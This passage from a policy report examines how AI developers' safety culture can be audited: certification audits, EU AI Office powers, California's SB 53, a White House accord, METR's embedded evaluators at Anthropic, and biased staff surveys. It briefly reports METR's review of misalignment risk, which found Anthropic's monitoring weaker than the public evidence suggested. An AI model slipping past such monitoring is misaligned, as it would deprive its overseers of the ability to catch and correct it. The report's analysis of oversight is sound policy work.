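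A certification audit under ISO/IEC 42001 normally has two stages. The auditor first reads the policies to see whether the company is ready, then visits or holds remote interviews to check that staff follow the policies. The company has to correct any major failure the auditor finds to meet a requirement before it can get the certificate. A certificate lasts three years, with a shorter check each year.

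The interviews can reveal something about culture. If an auditor asks six engineers how to report a concern and four don't know, the company has documented a reporting channel but hasn't made it widely known. But the company decides which parts of its business to certify, pays the certifier and usually knows when the auditor is coming.

Poly Implant Prothèse, a French manufacturer of breast implants, exploited these weaknesses. The German certifier TÜV Rheinland approved its quality system for years while the company was filling implants with industrial silicone. Staff hid the silicone before auditors visited, and the fraud was discovered only after French government inspectors visited in 2010. An AI developer with poor habits would have less physical evidence to hide, and could prepare for an audit by briefing its staff on the whistleblower policy the week before.

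Illinois will require annual audits from 2028, a schedule that suits companies that change slowly. If a developer releases a model every two months, each audit will cover six releases, the oldest nearly a year old. The auditor could still learn a lot from these releases, but the audit would come too late to affect any of them.

The audit will also be easier to pass if the company has promised little, because vague wording is hard to audit and to enforce.

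Financial auditing had a similar problem with independence. After the Enron fraud of 2001, Congress barred accounting firms from selling many consulting services to the listed companies they audit. It also made a committee of independent directors responsible for hiring the auditor, so that executives could not easily replace one who challenged them. AI developers could adopt the second rule without waiting for a law.

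### What regulators can demand

The EU's AI Office has stronger powers than any private auditor. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, it can require a developer of general-purpose models to hand over documents and information, and an incorrect or misleading answer can itself lead to a fine. Article 92 lets it evaluate a model, with access to the source code if necessary, and appoint independent experts to help. Before demanding access, it can open a "structured dialogue" with the developer about its internal testing and procedures.

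As with nuclear inspections, the Office would learn more about culture by asking about a particular incident than by asking for a general statement. EU competition officials can search a company's premises and question its staff, but the Act's provisions on general-purpose models give the Office no express power to do either, so it could easily miss an employee who had seen a problem but never written it down.

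The Office has held these powers only since August, and its first requests for information do not appear to have led to a fine by early December. It can also use the self-assessments that signatories to the EU Code must carry out at least once a year while a model is on the market. In these, signatories assess whether they have followed their own frameworks and identify any lapses. If a large company never reports a lapse, either it follows its framework unusually well or its assessments are not thorough.

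Financial regulators have gone further. Since about 2011, the Dutch central bank has used psychologists alongside ordinary supervisors to examine behaviour at banks and insurers. They interview staff, run surveys and sit in on board meetings to see who speaks and who gets interrupted. The AI Office could hire people with the same skills, but it would probably need a developer's consent before they could observe its meetings.

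*Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment's November 2026 report on implementing California's SB 53, explains that the law is meant to generate evidence about risks for later policies to use. The law gives the state incident reports and regular summaries of risk, and employees can submit their own reports, but it doesn't require routine audits. State officials will probably look closely at a company's internal decisions only after an incident or a tip.

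Singer and colleagues conclude that California needs to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem", meaning the people and organisations able to test companies' claims. They also identify the level of detail in company frameworks as one of the early choices that will shape the law's effect for years. Detail matters to evaluation because even a very good evaluator can't verify that a company has kept a promise if the promise is too vague.

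The same report shows how small the pool of experts is. Since working on it, one of its writers has joined Anthropic, another has joined the California office that receives developers' incident reports, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. None of these moves is improper, but a state will not find many evaluators who understand frontier models and have no ties to the companies.

### The White House accord

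On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", usually called the White House accord. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the companies promised to have controls to monitor what their models can do and whether they are aligned, and to give the staff who oversee them enough power.

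Under the accord's other promises, each company would hire an independent external auditor to assess whether its controls were working, and set up a board committee to evaluate the reports of internal and external auditors (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). On paper, this is close to the three lines model, with an outside auditor added.

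The accord set no dates. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the companies agreed some in early December:

- **By 31 December 2026,** each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls.
- **By 31 January 2027,** each will have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

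A company could meet the auditing deadline by signing a contract on 30 December. The published deadlines set no date for the auditor to finish and don't specify what the auditor may see or whether anyone outside the company will read the result. The deadline for hiring the auditor is also a month before the deadline for the standards, so there may be little to audit at first. The early start could help if the auditor points out gaps in the draft standards, but an auditor who helps to write a standard will find that standard harder to criticise later.

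Trump called the accord "morally binding", and Duball notes that nobody announced a way to enforce it. On the scale used for other instruments, it is a suggestion. If the signatories copied its promises into their published frameworks, California could enforce them against large developers. According to the accord, its steps might one day become law.

Critics told Rugaber and colleagues that the accord's language was too vague and relied too much on self-policing. The reporters also point out that the companies already did some of what it calls for, such as OpenAI's board committee on safety. Meta and xAI would have to change more to meet the accord. Each scored 10% on outside audit in the SaferAI study because they had only mentioned that they might involve external experts. If both have a competent auditor with real access by the spring, the accord will have changed their practices.

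### Evaluators inside the company

Companies are on their best behaviour when an auditor visits only once a year. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a more continuous check. In a passage quoted in SE Gyges's *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), he called on each frontier developer to give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The team would verify that the company was keeping its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products. Amodei compared this to banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees.

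In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun work on these terms. Six METR employees now have desks and equipment in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions but can require them to redact some sensitive findings.

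#### What access adds

Even limited access can change an outsider's view. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed the company's August report for METR under older terms, using only the internal version. They agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe caused by misaligned models was low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause one. They gave less credit to the company's safeguards and training, and did not think the report came close to ruling out misalignment with confidence.

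The internal version also contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, which led Jurkovic and colleagues to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public version might have agreed that the risk was low but trusted the monitoring too much. Such misplaced trust will matter when the models become more capable.

METR had more access for a second review, published on 5 November. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold. A company under commercial pressure might be tempted to decide such a borderline question in its own favour, so a second opinion is valuable even if the company turns out to be right.

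The public learned less than METR did. For the companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR was free to disclose the redactions and to publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what evidence is missing, but they have to trust METR about what it contains.

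METR's 2026 assessments show how much the terms can vary. The table also includes the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR's pilot study of misalignment risks from AI agents used inside four developers, and METR's (2026) pre-release assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1.

| Assessment | What METR worked from | What the company could do to the text |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot study, February to March | Participation by Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI | Redact; apart from cases the report notes, METR said nothing important to its conclusions was missing |
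| Claude Mythos 5.1, September | Mainly company data, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and one staff interview; also 10 business days of access to the model | Review and edit, with METR approving the final version |
| Misalignment review, October | The internal Risk Report | Veto or redact; Anthropic did neither, and METR made minor changes after its comments |
| AI research study, November | Extensive non-public data | Redact, but METR could disclose this |

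All four assessments mainly covered models and the evidence on their risks. METR's earlier work on the Hugging Face incident also left out how OpenAI's staff had responded. So no embedded evaluator has yet published an account of how a frontier developer handles an objection. The new arrangement could lead to one, because people who work in an office for months hear about disagreements that Risk Reports leave out. They will hear less if staff are afraid to talk to them, which is one reason the October dismissals at OpenAI also matter to evaluators at other companies.

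#### How independent are they?

SE Gyges argues that METR can't be a meaningful check on Anthropic because it is too close to the company, has too few staff, and depends on access that Anthropic could withdraw. METR discloses that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would normally have to step aside.

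The essay appeared a month before Anthropic announced its terms, and the lack of a veto answers part of the complaint. METR also did the Mythos 5.1 assessment unpaid, so it had no fee to protect. The point about access is harder to answer, because if METR published something damaging and Anthropic then ended the arrangement, METR would lose the access that makes its work useful. Anthropic would get bad publicity, but nobody could order it to let METR back in.

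Anthropic's criteria require evaluators to have expertise and independence, and bar them from holding equity in the company they evaluate. Anthropic names the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator. In December 2025 the two companies announced a partnership under which Accenture would train about 30,000 of its staff to use Claude and help clients adopt it. Accenture is large enough not to depend on this business, but a consultant who found Claude unsafe would be giving bad news to one of Accenture's partners and some of its clients.

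Evaluators need skill as well as access. Irene Solaiman, who leads policy at Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter too, according to EconoTimes. A repeatable test also helps protect against the influence of evaluators' close ties to the company, because someone without such ties can run it again.

#### Government evaluators

A government evaluator would be harder to remove. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, but Transformer reported in December that most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start. Amodei's legislative proposals, published in November, also include evaluators inside developers.

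In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to examine why its supervisors had missed the problems that led to the financial crisis. Beim found that they had been too deferential to the banks they supervised. People who work alongside a company's staff for years can come to accept its view of what is normal, whether or not the company pays them.

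Problems can also remain unfixed after they are found. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, supervisors had 31 open findings against it, about three times as many as at similar banks. An evaluator inside an AI developer could write many accurate memos about rushed testing with as little effect, unless someone has a duty to answer each one by a deadline.

### What a staff survey could show

Under the EU Code, one sign of a healthy risk culture is that anonymous surveys find staff comfortable raising concerns. But the people with the most to say about a poor culture may be the least likely to answer. Suppose 600 of a developer's 1,000 employees feel comfortable raising concerns and 400 don't. Of the comfortable employees, 80% answer the survey. Only 40% of the others do, because they expect no good to come of it. A quarter of the uncomfortable employees who answer claim to be comfortable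 because they don't trust the promise of anonymity. The survey would then show about 81% of respondents as comfortable, although only 60% of all employees are.

| | Comfortable staff | Uncomfortable staff | Total | Share comfortable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employed by the company | 600 | 400 | 1,000 | 60% |
| Answer the survey | 480 | 160 | 640 | 75% |
| Claim to be comfortable | 480 | 40 | 520 | 81% of answers |

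The company reports 81% when the true share is 60%, without having cheated. It would easily pass the 70% line that the Future of Life Institute suggests. A reader who asked for the response rate could work out how far off the reported figure might be. If 520 people answered positively and 360 did not respond, the true share could be anywhere from 52% to 88%, even if everyone who answered was honest.

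A company-wide average can also hide the answers of the people who matter most. If 30 of the 1,000 employees test models for dangerous capabilities and only five of them feel comfortable, while 80% of everyone else does, the average is still 78%. The AI Office would learn much more from the testers' result. But in a team of 30, and even more so in a team of five, staff may fear that managers can work out who wrote what. An outside organisation could hold the individual answers and give the company only broad totals.

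It also helps to ask people what they have done. "Do you feel comfortable raising concerns?" invites a polite answer, so a better question is "Have you kept a safety concern to yourself in the past six months?" Survey researchers use a technique called *randomised response* for sensitive questions like this. Each person privately tosses a coin, answers "yes" if it lands heads, and tells the truth if it lands tails, so nobody else can tell whether a particular "yes" was prompted by the coin. If 60% of all answers are "yes", about 50 percentage points come from people who tossed heads. The other 10 come from the half who tossed tails and answered truthfully, so roughly 20% of respondents have kept a concern to themselves.

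The method's privacy protection makes its results less precise. With 640 answers, the 20% estimate could be off by about eight points either way. The method also doesn't account for people who never open the survey. It would still be more useful in a yearly survey than a question to which nearly everyone ticks "agree".

Interviews can explain survey results that the survey alone can't. If a third of engineers say they have kept a concern to themselves, an interviewer can ask what it was and what they thought would happen if they raised it. A company that chooses eight enthusiastic team leaders for interview will look healthy, so the interviewer should pick names at random and include people who have recently left.

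### Can a company stage all of it?

A sceptic would expect companies to game any measure of culture once something depends on the result. Managers would remind staff before the survey that a bad score could delay the next model, and lawyers would teach people to put one mild objection in the minutes of each release meeting. After two years the company would have excellent figures but its habits would not have changed. The regulator would be worse off than before, because the figures would give it a reason to stop looking.

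The usual answer to the risk of faked signals is to check several, because they are hard to fake all at once, but this works only if the checks are independent. Suppose a company with a poor culture has a 60% chance of passing any single check. Its chance of passing four independent checks is only about 13%. But if one compliance team writes the policies, runs the survey, chooses the interviewees and briefs the auditor, its skill at presentation helps with all four, and the chance of passing them all could be close to 60%.

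Adding checks also makes good companies more likely to fail at least one. If a company with a good culture has a 10% chance of failing each check by bad luck, it has a 34% chance of failing at least one of the four. A regulator that punished every failure would therefore punish many good companies. One that investigated only after two failures would investigate about 5% of the good companies and 52% of the bad ones. These numbers are made up, but real checks involve the same trade-off, which favours treating a bad result as a reason to ask questions rather than as a breach.

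A company can influence the result of any check that it can prepare for and produce by itself, such as a survey it designs or a policy it writes. It has much less control over reports that staff send straight to a regulator, accounts from former employees, or incidents that outsiders discover. The company's own figures also become more useful when an investigator can check them against these sources for contradictions. If 90% of staff say they can raise concerns freely, but outsiders keep discovering incidents that employees had noticed weeks earlier, something is wrong with the survey or with what happens to concerns after people raise them.

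An investigator could also choose one real warning and follow it from the first message to the final decision. To fake that trail, a company would have to alter test logs, chat messages and meeting records written by many people at different times, which is difficult and, if the company gives the altered records to a regulator, likely to be illegal. If people at the company are too frightened to put warnings in writing, there may be nothing to follow, and a well-designed anonymous survey would probably give a better idea of the problem.
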